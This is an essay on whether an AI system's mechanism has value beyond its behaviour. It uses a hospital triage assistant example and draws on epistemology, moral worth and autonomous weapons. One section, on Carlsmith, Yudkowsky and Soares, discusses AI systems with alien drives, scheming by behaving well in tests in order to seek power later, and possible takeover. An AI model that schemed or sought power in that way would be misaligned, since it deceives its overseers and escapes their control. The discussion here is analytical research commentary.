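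Internal evidence is therefore most valuable when tests can't reproduce real use, when failures are very rare but disastrous, or when the system will change after the last test. The 80% and 10% figures are invented, and a check with unmeasured error rates may be much less valuable.

### Deviant routes need not be fragile

The example deliberately says nothing about whether the fragile route is the one the designers intended. Machine learning researchers often make failure under distribution shift part of what they mean by a shortcut, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports. A deviant route need not fail, so all four combinations are possible:

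| | Robust | Fragile |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended route** | Assistant A goes by the symptoms and copes with new forms | An assistant applies the hospital's guideline, as intended, and goes wrong when a new disease makes the guideline out of date |
| **Deviant route** | An assistant relies on a real sign of illness that doctors had overlooked | Assistant B goes by the table of vital signs |

Language models' arithmetic may be an example of a strange but sound method. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add them by what amounts to rotation, like moving the hand of a clock. The developers presumably never planned this, but turning by one angle and then another does add the angles, so the method's strangeness alone is no reason to expect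 mistakes.

A proof in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) helps to show what makes a deviant route fragile. Let y be the correct answer and h the system's answer. Let h̄ be the system's average answer when the relevant features stay the same and the misleading cue varies. With E standing for the average over deployed cases,

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²].

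The left side is the system's error. The last term measures how far the cue moves its answers, and reliance on the cue adds exactly that much error. But the proof assumes that in deployment the cue carries no information about the answer beyond what the relevant features provide. If tables still accompany urgent cases at the next hospital, that assumption may well be false, and B's reliance on them need not add any error. It adds error to the extent that tables stop being a sign of urgency, regardless of what the designers intended.

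### Carlsmith on alien motives

Motives can be deviant as well. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will leave AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour. They argue that what such a system wanted most would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent one could take over the world to get it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) finds it plausible that the drives will be alien, meaning structured by concepts unlike human ones, but denies that this is enough to make disaster likely. Carlsmith, a philosopher, was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, but spoke only for himself.

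His argument depends on what people want the system to do. If they let it reshape the entire future according to its own goals, he accepts that slightly wrong goals could be ruinous. But he would rather have systems that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize power. Their motives need to produce safe behaviour only on the dangerous inputs they actually meet, meaning those that give them a real chance to misbehave. Alien motives will lead to odd behaviour on some possible input, but further arguments are needed to show that the systems will meet such inputs and that the odd behaviour will be an attempt to seize power.

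Carlsmith compares honesty in an AI with cat recognition in an image classifier. Classifiers make mistakes on doctored pictures that would not fool a person, so they presumably recognise cats in a partly alien way, but they still label many unfamiliar pictures correctly. An AI might be motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training and testing but differs from it in certain other cases. It could still behave honestly in every case that matters. People's concepts of honesty differ too, and two people may disagree about far-fetched examples while both being trustworthy in practice.

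Carlsmith adds that it is easier to label unfamiliar cats than to produce the most catlike image possible, because a search for extremes exploits any error in the concept. Honest people usually rule out lies and then choose among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than trying to be as honest as possible. If AI systems refuse power in the same way, he thinks small errors in their concepts should be less dangerous.

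This argument applies the predictor view to motives. It is a convincing criticism of the step from "alien" to "catastrophic", but it gives much less reason to think that any particular system is safe. Carlsmith says that alien motives make behaviour in new situations harder to predict. He also sets aside scheming, in which a system behaves well in tests so that it can seek power later, although he is very worried about it and thinks that alien motives could cause it. Cat classifiers don't scheme, so the comparison with them doesn't address this risk. Human-like motives would not remove every risk either, since a system with a difficult long-term goal and a sincere objection to lying might still find a harmful plan that involves no lies. Carlsmith's optimism is mainly about systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help people find an alternative to building superintelligence with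 alien drives. He considers building such a superintelligence extremely dangerous.

The main disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about changed systems. They argue that today's AI systems only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but that a superintelligent one would meet them constantly, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. They compare this with human evolution, in which desires for sex and rich food once led people to have children, but contraception and ice cream later showed that people had never wanted reproductive success itself. The cat classifier example doesn't rebut this argument, because it involves a fixed system classifying new pictures.

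Carlsmith agrees that gains in capability are especially frightening. He suggests that developers could make a system more capable only where it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it at its new level before putting it where it could. At that final step, the system would face new inputs but would no longer be changing. The plan is reasonable, but it works only if developers keep to that order.

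Others would rather make the motives human-like from the start. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, by the researcher Steven Byrnes, considers using people's innate social and moral drives as a model for the motives of a hypothetical AI that works like a brain. Byrnes reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI systems probably can too. But nobody yet knows what code would produce such drives.

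In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith accepts that some tasks may require motives much closer to human ones. His main example is manipulation. People disagree about when emotional rhetoric becomes manipulative, and a system that could predict their reactions far better than any advertiser would face such borderline cases all the time. It could not always ask for guidance, because the way it phrased the question might determine the answer. A concept that only roughly matched the human one might not be good enough. He worries that this problem is urgent, because people would already be exposed to manipulation by the systems they were using to solve it.

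## Why knowledge is thought better than a lucky true belief

On the predictor view, a mechanism matters only for the behaviour it will lead to. Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, has the most developed debate about whether a good source has any other value. Suppose that one traveller consults a good map, another guesses, and both correctly believe that the road on the right leads to the city. Most philosophers would say that only the traveller with the map *knows* this, and that knowing is better than being right by luck, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why it is better.

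### The road to Larissa

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates points out that a true belief about the road to Larissa will get a traveller there as well as knowledge would. Meno then wonders why people value knowledge more. Socrates answers by comparing true beliefs to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which could move. An untied statue isn't worth much, because it won't stay with its owner. In the translation published by Perseids, true opinions also "run away out of the human soul" unless someone fastens them with "causal reasoning", which turns them into knowledge.

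The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* explains how the tether might help. If the road to Larissa at first seems to head the wrong way, a traveller who had only guessed the route might lose confidence and turn back, while one who knew it would probably keep going. On this reading, Plato's answer is close to the predictor view, since the tether matters because of what the traveller does next. Similarly, a triage assistant that reached the right advice by luck might drop it as soon as a doctor questioned it.

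In *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, Goldman and Olsson (2009) call the evidence that knowledge is better than lucky true belief "shaky", because philosophers infer this from their own theories and not from what ordinary people say or choose. They also describe a weak sense of "know" in which knowing something just means having a true belief about it, so knowledge can't be worth more than true belief. For example, someone who wants to find out how many people in a room know that Vienna is the capital of Austria will count everyone who has the information, however they got it. The dispute is about a stronger sense, in which a lucky guess doesn't count as knowledge.

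### The swamping argument

Goldman and Olsson defend *reliabilism*, roughly the theory that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, such as good eyesight in daylight. Critics object that reliabilists can't explain why knowledge is better than true belief. In Goldman and Olsson's version, the objection goes like this:

- (S1) Knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable process.
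- (S2) If a belief is true, coming from a reliable process does not make it more valuable.
- (S3) So knowledge is no more valuable than true belief that comes from an unreliable process.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski supports S2 by comparing beliefs with espresso. A reliable espresso machine is good because espresso is good, but a delicious cup is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Pritchard (2016), in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, asks whether you would pay more for one of two identical cups because of the machine that made it. Once you have the good coffee, its value "swamps" the value of its source.

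S2 needs a further premise, *veritism*, which holds that getting true beliefs is all that matters in inquiry. Pritchard argues that veritism is the real target of the argument, because the same reasoning applies to anything that people value only as a means to truth, including good evidence. He also thinks that veritists can accept the conclusion once they state it carefully. On their view, knowledge is no better than true belief *as far as inquiry goes*, but it may still be better in other ways, such as by being more useful in practice.

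A similar argument can be made about AI. If correct behaviour is all that matters about a system, a good mechanism adds nothing to behaviour that is already correct. But defenders of the intrinsic view deny that correct behaviour is all that matters, so this argument has the same gap as the screening-off argument. The gap is harder to see in the espresso example because taste is nearly all that most people want from coffee. Even then, some of them will pay more for an identical cup if the farm that grew the beans treated its workers well.

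According to the encyclopedia, J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis raise another worry. If reliability adds no value to a true belief, it should also add none to a false one. Since every belief is either true or false, good grounds would then seem never to make a belief better, which they find hard to accept. One possible reply is that reliability is valuable while nobody can yet tell whether the belief is true. A hospital is usually in that position when an assistant gives it new advice.

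### More true beliefs to come

Goldman and Olsson propose two ways out, which they regard as compatible. Olsson prefers the *conditional probability solution*, which accepts S2 and looks to the future. A driver on the way to Larissa has to choose correctly at two forks, and the car's navigation system gives the right direction at the first. If the system is reliable, it will probably be right at the second fork too. If it was right by chance, it may well not be. Let K mean that the driver knows which way to turn at the first fork, T that the driver merely has a true belief about it, and F that the driver goes on to form more true beliefs of a similar kind. The claim is that

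P(F | K) > P(F | T).

Goldman and Olsson say that this holds because of four facts about the world. Similar problems tend to recur, the method someone used before is usually still available, people tend to reuse a method that has caused them no trouble, and a method that is reliable in one situation is likely to be reliable in similar ones. In *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem*, Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues (2022) later tried to strengthen the evidence for these conditions, and suggested that they describe what it takes for an organism to be well adapted, as a believer, to its environment.

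This solution parallels the predictor view. AI systems may satisfy the condition about reuse better than people do, because a deployed model keeps the same mechanism until somebody changes it. The condition about similar situations is less certain to hold, because distribution shift can make a mechanism unreliable.

*In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (Olsson 2009) calls the extra value of knowledge "indicator value", which is another name for evidential value. Olsson adds that the driver must have used the reliable method, because people tend to stick with the methods they have used. A good map left in the glove compartment is therefore weak evidence that the driver will find the way next time. Similarly, if a network encodes a patient's symptoms but doesn't rely on them, the hospital has little reason to expect good advice from it.

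Jonathan Kvanvig, a leading critic of reliabilism, objects with an example. Suppose you have one list of shops that sell chocolate and another of shops that sell it and are likely to sell it. If you only want chocolate, the second list is no better than the first. Olsson replies that the example leaves out the future from the start. Goldman and Olsson have a better comparison. A thousand dollars plus a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning another thousand is worth more than a thousand dollars alone. A probability adds value when it is the probability of a further good, not of one you already have.

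Pritchard accepts that reliable sources are valuable because of what they will produce, but he says this value belongs to the source (the coffee machine) and not to the belief it produces (the cup of coffee). The original question was whether a particular true belief is better for having come from a reliable source. Olsson answers that the belief itself is no more valuable, but the driver's whole state of knowing is, because it includes having used the reliable method. This answer may seem to change the subject. Pritchard's objection is much less of a problem for the predictor view of AI, because a hospital that buys a triage assistant is buying a source of future answers rather than a single answer.

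The solution also works only while some of the results are still open. Suppose that a reliable navigation system is right at each fork with a probability of 0.9, an unreliable one with a probability of 0.5, and that only the number of true beliefs has value. If the driver is right at the first of two forks, the expected total is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 with the reliable system and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 with the unreliable one, so the reliable system is worth an extra 0.4. But if the driver is right at both forks, the total is 2 with either system, and reliability again adds no value beyond that of the true beliefs.

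Kvanvig also thinks that the solution makes the value of knowledge depend too much on circumstances. Goldman and Olsson quote him as wanting to establish the "unqualified value of knowledge over true belief", whereas their four conditions normally hold but not always. They reply that most claims about value have exceptions. Money is good to have, even though some people are killed for theirs. Kvanvig (2011), in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, concludes that none of the recent attempts to escape the problem succeeds. Goldman and Olsson's reply is a reasonable defence of an everyday generalisation, but if someone is convinced that a good mechanism is *always* better, future results can't be the reason.

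Other critics doubt the claim about probability itself. Jäger (2011), in *Reliability and Future True Belief*, describes a driver with five crossroads ahead whose generally reliable navigation system is right at the first two and wrong at the other three. If the driver had instead guessed correctly at the first two, then bought a better system at a service station and taken the right road at the rest, guessing would have led to more true beliefs than the reliable method did. Olsson and Jönsson (2011), in *Kinds of Learning and the Likelihood of Future True Beliefs*, had answered an earlier version of this example by saying that their claim is statistical, so unusual cases don't refute it. They hold that knowledge has extra value by default, unless there is reason to think that one of the conditions fails. Jäger replies that, as far as he knows, nobody has collected any statistics.

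Jäger's driver doesn't refute a claim about what usually happens, but such a claim needs data. His story is also plausible for software. The hospital will replace an assistant that makes obvious mistakes in its first week, possibly with an excellent one, but may keep a mediocre assistant for years.

### How a means might become an end

Goldman prefers the other proposal, *value autonomization*, which concerns how people come to value things. Reliable processes regularly produce true beliefs, so people value processes of that type. They then extend this value to every instance of the type, even one that happens to produce a false belief. They value money in the same way, whether or not a particular sum ever buys anything they enjoy. Goldman and Olsson suggest that people eventually value reliable processes for their own sake. The value of a reliable process can then be added to the value of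 the true belief it produces.

Goldman and Olsson recognise that the last step is essential. People value aspirin because it regularly relieves headaches, but relief that follows an aspirin is no better than relief that comes by itself. Goldman and Olsson think motives are different. People may have first valued kindness because it leads to kind actions, but they now think a good deed done from a good motive is better than the same deed done from a bad one.

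If the same thing happened with AI, it would explain why the intrinsic view appeals to people. Engineers would begin by wanting sound mechanisms because these lead to good behaviour, and would end up wanting them for their own sake. Goldman and Olsson admit, however, that their hypothesis lacks rigorous empirical support. It is also a hypothesis about what people do value, and they may be wrong to value it. Pritchard gives the example of a miser who has seen so often what money can buy that he now values it for itself. Pritchard thinks a veritist who valued reliability for itself would be making the same mistake.

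Goldman and Olsson reply that philosophers have little except intuitions to go on when deciding what has value, and that psychology can help explain those intuitions. But such an explanation can also count against the intrinsic view. If habit would lead people to value good mechanisms for their own sake whether or not this was justified, then the fact that they value them this way is weak evidence that it is justified.

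Pritchard allows that motives may be a special case. He argues that morally good actions are good without qualification, so a reliable route to them may be too, while true beliefs may be good only from the standpoint of inquiry. If he is right, the proposal might work better for AI systems than for beliefs, since saving a patient's life is good from any standpoint. But headache relief is presumably also good without qualification, and nobody thinks this makes aspirin good for its own sake. So if good motives are good for their own sake, it is probably not because of what they lead to.

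### Credit and Princess Diana's dress

Other philosophers think knowledge is valuable for more than its results. Zagzebski objects that reliabilists treat a belief as a product and its source as a machine, which leaves the source outside what they evaluate. She would rather count the source as part of the knowledge, much as people consider a motive when they evaluate an action. Wayne Riggs, John Greco and Ernest Sosa argue in different ways that someone who knows deserves credit for being right.

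Riggs compares Maude, who won an Olympic gold medal, with Martin, who found one on a walk in the woods. Sosa's archer may hit the target through skill or because a lucky gust of wind carries the arrow there, but only the skilful shot is the archer's achievement. According to Sosa, people want to reach the truth through their own performance, and they want this for its own sake. On this view, knowledge has a value that doesn't depend on the person ever using the same ability again.

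Zagzebski thinks a valuable cause can't pass its value on to a separate effect. Goldman and Olsson disagree, pointing out that a dress that belonged to Princess Diana is worth more than an exact copy simply because she owned it. Like Lincoln's pen, the dress seems to have final value because of its history. A true belief or a correct piece of advice could in principle have final value because of where it came from.

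This removes an obstacle for the intrinsic view but does little to support it. Most facts about an object's past add nothing to its value. A dress, for example, isn't worth more because a reliable sewing machine stitched it. Defenders of the view have to explain why the history of a belief is more like Diana's ownership than like the sewing machine. Credit is the best explanation they have, because it connects the history with something people already admire.

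Goldman and Olsson have two objections to credit theories. They think Zagzebski asks too much when she requires knowers to love truth, since a dog can know where it buried a bone. They also argue that credit doesn't always go with knowledge, using an example from Edmund Gettier. Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true, though few philosophers would call it knowledge. He reasoned just as well as he would have if Jones had owned the car, so it is hard to see why he deserves less credit.

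A credit theorist could answer that credit depends both on using one's skill and on being right *because of* it. Smith used his skill, but he was right because of where Brown happened to be. This seems a fair reply, but it means that people can deserve less credit because of facts they cannot detect.

### A model that answers once

The theories differ most clearly when there is no future behaviour to predict. Suppose an engineer starts up a triage model, asks it about one patient, receives the correct advice and then deletes every copy. Nobody will ever build another model like it. In one version, the model based its advice on the patient's symptoms, and in the other on the table of vital signs, but the patient receives the right treatment in both.

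If correct results are all that matter, the two versions are equally good. The conditional probability solution implies the same, because a deleted model can't give any more correct answers. Pritchard mentions a similar human case, in which a believer knows that death is moments away and so expects no further true beliefs. Goldman and Olsson accept this sort of consequence. They hold that someone who learns a skill, uses it once and dies can still have had knowledge, but that this knowledge has no extra predictive value when their four conditions fail. Olsson and Jönsson's default value doesn't apply either, because there is good reason to think that the conditions fail.

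On the predictor view, the mechanism still matters before the answer arrives. A patient who had to rely on one of the two models, without knowing whether urgent cases would have a table, should choose the one that goes by symptoms. The mechanism would also matter afterwards if the engineer planned to train similar models. The example can test the intrinsic view only if it excludes both reasons.

Many people may still feel that the model that went by the symptoms did better. Someone who holds the predictor view can use value autonomization to explain this feeling away. On that account, people learned to prefer such mechanisms in ordinary cases, where the preference is useful, and they apply the same preference in this case, where it isn't.

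Credit theories come closest to justifying the feeling. One model was right because it could judge how ill the patient was. The other is like an archer who aims at the wrong target but hits the right one because a steady wind always carries the arrow there. This difference remains after the models are deleted, just as Maude's medal would be no less of an achievement if she never competed again.

It is less clear that a model can deserve credit. Perhaps the credit belongs to the people who trained it, as the intelligence in Block's conversation table belongs to the people who wrote it. In *Epistemic Value in the Subpersonal Vale*, Carter and Rupert question the usual assumption that the extra value of knowledge must lie in the states of a whole person or agent. They argue that it may lie partly in *subpersonal* states, which are states of the processes inside a thinker. If that were also true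 of software, a good mechanism could have this value even in a model that knows nothing and deserves no credit. But Carter and Rupert would still need to explain why such states are valuable apart from the truths they help to produce, and the swamping argument would apply to any explanation based on results.

The comparison between beliefs and AI behaviour is also imperfect because a mechanism can be reliable without being the intended one. Assistant B is extremely reliable in its own department. If B had beliefs, a simple reliabilist would have to say that it *knew* which patients needed emergency care. So even a sound argument that knowledge is better than a lucky true belief would not show that an intended mechanism is better than an unintended one. Credit theories do better only if they can explain why spotting tables is the wrong ability to use.

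Plato's tether is also hard to apply to a model's advice, because a belief can last for years, while giving advice is a single act. Once the model is deleted, the advice survives only in the mind of the doctor who received it, and how firmly the doctor holds on to it depends on their own reasons.

In one respect, the question makes more sense for AI than for belief. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected to Olsson that nobody ever has to choose between knowing something and merely believing it truly, at least from their own point of view. Olsson replied that someone else can see the difference, such as a friend who realises that a traveller's guide is only guessing. People who evaluate AI systems are in the friend's position, and they often have to choose between two systems that have both been right so far.

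The greatest difference is between what people want from beliefs and what they want from actions. Veritism, the view that truth is all that matters in inquiry, is at least plausible, but it is much less plausible that a good result is all that matters when someone acts, because people also care whether a helper meant to help. A triage model's advice is both a judgement about a patient and something done to that patient, and veritism was meant to cover only the judgement.

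## Doing the right thing for the right reasons

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business. His customers get what they are owed, but most people would say he deserves no moral credit. In philosophers' terms, his fair pricing is right but lacks moral worth. Mill similarly said that a motive affects how people should judge the agent, not whether the act was right. Moral worth also differs from virtue, which concerns a person's whole character, so a mean person can deserve credit for doing one generous thing for a good reason.

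Defenders of the intrinsic view need a value that a mechanism can have apart from its usefulness. Moral worth looks like a good candidate because it depends on why an agent acted, not on what happened next. A model that its engineer deletes after one answer could still have it, just as it could have the credit that some philosophers give people for knowing things. But moral worth can support the intrinsic view only if good motives earn credit for something other than their reliability, and only if a machine can have such motives.

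### Two accounts of the right reasons

Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits hold that people deserve credit for a right action when they do it for the reasons that make it right. A woman who runs into a burning house to save a child deserves credit if she does so because the child needs help. She does not have to think about morality, but she must care about the child for the child's own sake, and not just want people to call her a hero.

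Barbara Herman, Paulina Sliwa and Zoë Johnson King are closer to Kant and hold that an agent must do the right thing *because* it is right. According to the definitions quoted in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney, 2023), Sliwa requires the agent to know that the act is right, while Johnson King requires only that the agent do the right thing deliberately.

The standard example in favour of Arpaly and Markovits's view is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has absorbed the morality of slave owners, so he believes he is doing wrong and feels guilty. He helps because he cares about Jim. Many readers think he deserves credit, even though his motive can't be a belief that helping Jim is right.

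Herman's side replies that kindness is too unreliable. In a version of her example, a passer-by sees an artist struggling to carry a heavy painting out of a museum and helps because he likes to help. He would have helped a thief just as readily, so he did the right thing only by luck. Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, points out that few people want to help so indiscriminately. She thinks the real worry is that a wish to help gives no *assurance* that the person would turn the thief away.

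Singh, in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, argues that neither account rules out luck. Jack, a surgeon, saves a stranger from a snake bite because saving lives interests him, though he sees nothing morally important in it. He acts on a feature that makes the act right, but Singh thinks it is a coincidence that what interests him matters morally. Simon helps a friend move house because it is right, but he believes that morality consists of helping friends and harming enemies. His mistaken theory gives the correct answer only by coincidence. Singh concludes that an agent must respond to the features that make the act right *and* do so because she takes them to make it right.

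B's advice would have no moral worth on any of these accounts, since a table at the top of a page isn't what makes emergency care right. A's advice may have none either, even though A relies on the symptoms, which are evidence of what the patient needs. If A reads them only to get high ratings from doctors, it resembles a shopkeeper who knows what a fair price is and charges it only to make a profit. If A aims at the patient's recovery but doesn't know that recovery matters morally, it resembles Jack. Arpaly and Markovits might then grant its advice moral worth, while Singh would not. Tracking the right variables is therefore not enough for moral worth, which also depends on the goal they are used for.

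### Whether credit depends on robustness

Kant wrote that when an act merely happens to conform to the moral law, the conformity is "only very contingent and precarious", because other motives will often lead people to do wrong. This sounds like the predictor view. If people admire good motives only because they are reliable, moral worth gives the intrinsic view no independent support.

Singh thinks this reading of the shopkeeper is mistaken, because the shopkeeper would deserve no credit for charging fair prices out of self-interest, even if he did so with extreme reliability. This is a strong reply to anyone who explains credit by the agent's future conduct. It is a weaker reply to someone who explains credit by dispositions, because the shopkeeper would still cheat if honesty became unprofitable, even if that never happens.

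Isserow's argument goes further. She begins with two ideas that most philosophers in this debate accept, and argues that they conflict on the usual understanding of luck:

1. An act has moral worth only if it was no accident that the agent did the right thing.
2. An act's moral worth depends on the motives the agent actually had, and not on what she would have done in other circumstances.
3. On the usual understanding, it is no accident that she did the right thing only if her motives would also have led her to act rightly in other circumstances.
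4. So, on that understanding, moral worth depends on what she would have done in other circumstances, which contradicts the second idea.

Kantians think they can keep both ideas, but Isserow disagrees. Following Thomas Hurka, she notes that a person who wants to do her duty might also help the art thief if she wrongly believed that helping people matters more than property. Sliwa avoids this problem by requiring the person to know that the act is right. Someone who knows this could not easily have been mistaken, but that is still a claim about other circumstances.

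Isserow also thinks that the requirement excludes too many people. John sees a child drowning and is unsure whether taking the risk would violate his duties to himself. He is slightly more confident that he ought to save her, so he jumps in and rescues her. He didn't *know* this was right, but it seems harsh to deny him credit.

Isserow's solution is to reject the third step. Suppose a woman rescues her poodle from dangerous rapids. It seems irrelevant that she would not have jumped in for a heavier dog, such as a Great Dane, but damaging that she would not have jumped in without an audience. Both facts are about what she would have done in other circumstances, so that alone can't be what matters. According to Isserow, the second matters because it reveals that she was after applause on this occasion.

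On her own account, a right act is non-accidental if the agent cares about its rightness, or about what makes it right, for its own sake, and performs it competently. Competence here mainly means that the agent has justified beliefs about what they are doing. This excludes Cara, who sincerely wants to do her duty but flips a coin to decide whether to give to famine relief. It allows credit for John, and for children and people with bad characters who do not yet reliably act well.

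Isserow asks what someone would do in other situations to find out why they acted as they did in this one. Defenders of the predictor view reason in the opposite direction, examining a system's mechanism to find out what it would do in other situations. Isserow also holds that people value morally worthy acts for their own sakes, and not just as steps towards a good character. This would help a defender of the intrinsic view, though she supports it mostly by appeal to what people in fact value.

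The weak point in her argument is that she assumes a person's actual motive is more than a pattern of dispositions. It is hard to say what "she did it for the applause" means if it doesn't mean, at least in part, that she would have stayed on the bank without an audience. If motives consist of dispositions, then dispositions matter to moral worth after all, though only those that make up the motive behind the act.

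### Counting what the agent would have done

The philosopher Fearnley defended the opposite position in 2022. She accepts Arpaly and Markovits's view that an agent deserves credit only if it acts because of the features that make the act right, but adds that the agent must also be one that would do the right thing for those reasons in a range of other situations. Beyond that threshold, on her view, the more such situations there are, the more credit the agent deserves.

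Fearnley thinks this explains two things that the simpler view does not. One is that credit comes in degrees. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder measure credit by the strength of the good desire an act displays. Fearnley imagines two colleagues, Kirke and Lola, who each give a £500 bonus to UNICEF. Kirke's desire to help has a strength of 50 and barely outweighs his desire to keep the money, at 49. Lola's desire to help has a strength of 40, and she feels no temptation. On Arpaly and Schroeder's measure, Kirke deserves more credit, which seems wrong to Fearnley. She would ask how often each of them would still have given if they had been tired or hungry, or had forgotten their banking details.

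Fearnley's condition also deals with mixed motives. A politician volunteers at a food bank both to help poor people and to look good, and either motive would have been enough that day. On the simpler view, she seems to deserve credit because one of her motives was good. But if she would have stayed at home as soon as the press turned hostile, Fearnley gives the politician no credit, because she thinks it was mostly luck that both motives favoured the same action.

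Isserow objects that other situations are irrelevant. Aisha runs a marathon for charity, but would have given up if she had tripped at the start and broken her ankle. Nobody would think less of her. Fearnley agrees and limits the test to *normal* situations, meaning those that are statistically common and fit people's norms about how things should go. This excludes a broken ankle at the starting line but includes a hostile story about a politician. She also uses this limit to answer the objection that her account asks too much, since it doesn't require an agent to act well in every situation.

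Fearnley treats two other counterexamples in a similar way. Markovits describes a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life for strangers, but would have abandoned them if his dog had been in danger at the same moment. Fearnley replies that this would be a very unusual coincidence, so it doesn't count against the dog-lover. Isserow describes parents who make great sacrifices for their children, but might also favour them when that was wrong. Fearnley replies that the test should include only situations in which the same sacrifice would still be right, and devoted parents would pass it.

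These replies give sensible verdicts, but they depend heavily on what counts as "normal". A second politician might have exactly the same feelings but live in a country where newspapers never criticise volunteers. Hostile coverage would be abnormal there, so the test would ignore it and she might earn credit that the first politician does not. It seems odd that journalists' habits could make such a difference to what the two women deserve for similar acts done from the same motives. Fearnley's reply about the parents also limits the test, because a test that leaves out situations in which helping would be wrong can't be used against the passer-by who would have helped the art thief.

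Fearnley is closer to Isserow than she first appears, because both locate moral worth in the motive. Fearnley treats facts about what an agent would have done as a way to measure how strong the agent's good motive was, not as something that itself gives an act moral worth. They disagree about whether a weak or fragile motive can earn credit, and Isserow's examples of children and reforming wrongdoers give some reason to think that it can.

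Neither account treats robustness as enough for moral worth. Fearnley's first condition requires the right reasons, so a shopkeeper who was perfectly reliable for the wrong reasons would fail it. The debate therefore gives little support to the idea that moral worth is just reliability. On either account, if a system gave the right advice everywhere but for the wrong reasons, its advice would have no moral worth. But both accounts assume that the agent has motives, which is in doubt for a machine.

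### Weapons that make no mistakes

The best-known attempt to apply these ideas to machines concerns autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human involvement. Most objections to them are about mistakes, such as killing civilians. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection that would remain even if the weapons never made any. It can be reconstructed as follows:

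1. Anyone who decides whether a person lives or dies must decide for the right reasons, and not just reach the right decision.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must have some attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act.
3. Autonomous weapons have no such attitudes.
4. So an autonomous weapon kills without the right reasons, even if it picks exactly the targets that an ideal soldier would pick.
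5. So there is a serious moral objection to using it.

They note that Markovits's account would let them put the point in terms of moral worth, since such weapons cannot perform morally worthy actions. They allow that the objection could be outweighed, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

The first premise extends an old rule of just war theory, that a state needs both a just cause and the right intention to go to war. Purves and colleagues think individual soldiers need the right intention too. They support this with an everyday example from Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum. Someone who gives Mary flowers to cheer her up acts generously, while someone who gives her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous acts spitefully.

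Purves and colleagues mainly support their view with two imaginary soldiers who fight in a just war and obey all its rules. One is a racist who is glad of the chance to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. The other is a sociopath, whose story *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes at length. He takes no pleasure in killing, but the harm he does never gives him a reason to hold back. He fights well because of this indifference and because he is good at following orders. Purves and colleagues think that anyone troubled by sending such a man to war should also be troubled by sending a machine, which is no more able to act for moral reasons than he is. Armies let in the occasional sociopath by accident, but Purves and colleagues think a policy of recruiting large numbers of them would be much worse, and that replacing soldiers with machines would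 resemble such a policy.

The racist soldier supports the argument less well than the sociopath. He acts for a *bad* reason, and people may object to his hatred more than to his lack of a good reason. A machine hates nobody, so the sociopath is the closer comparison. But people may be uneasy about the sociopath because they suspect he will do something terrible as soon as his orders change or nobody is watching. He obeys the rules in the example, but readers may find this hard to believe fully. Someone who holds the predictor view could therefore explain the unease without accepting the first premise.

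The third premise is narrow because Purves and colleagues were writing about specialised weapons that, they said, could not play chess, diagnose an illness from a list of symptoms or pass Turing's test. Present-day language models can do such things, so an argument based on the limits of those weapons doesn't automatically apply to them. But Purves and colleagues also doubted that any computer would have a mind like a human one, and that doubt would apply to language models too.

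### Driverless cars and borrowed reasons

Dombrovszki objects that the argument applies to far more than weapons. A driverless car may have to choose which of two people to hit, and, like a weapon, it does not act for moral reasons. Purves and colleagues reply that cars exist for peaceful purposes, and that they will rarely make such choices, while weapons are built to make them all the time.

Dombrovszki answers that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, so only accidental killings of civilians should count in the comparison, which makes the difference in frequency small. That seems to miss the point, because the first premise covers lawful killings too. But he is right that a difference in frequency is not a difference in principle. Purves and colleagues partly concede this, saying that they are not ultimately worried if their argument rules out driverless cars, and that perhaps no autonomous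 system is fit to make life-and-death decisions.

A triage assistant is a harder case for them than a car. Its purpose is peaceful, but without supervision it routinely makes life-and-death decisions. If the argument succeeds for triage, it counts against A as much as against B, unless A can act for reasons and B can't. It might then be a reason to keep a doctor in charge, but not to prefer the assistant with the better mechanism.

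Another objection is that a machine doesn't need reasons of its own, because the people who use it have them. Dombrovszki argues that responsibility in an army lies with commanders, so it may be enough if the commanders give their orders with the right intention. He adds that the developers want the machine to resemble the sociopath in this respect, so that it will follow directions precisely. MacIntosh compares deploying a robot to sending a soldier into battle or a lawyer into a trial, since in each case someone acts through a deputy. Purves and colleagues reject the related idea that a soldier's motives don't matter because he acts in an official role. They point out that people care about a police officer's motives even when the officer is on duty.

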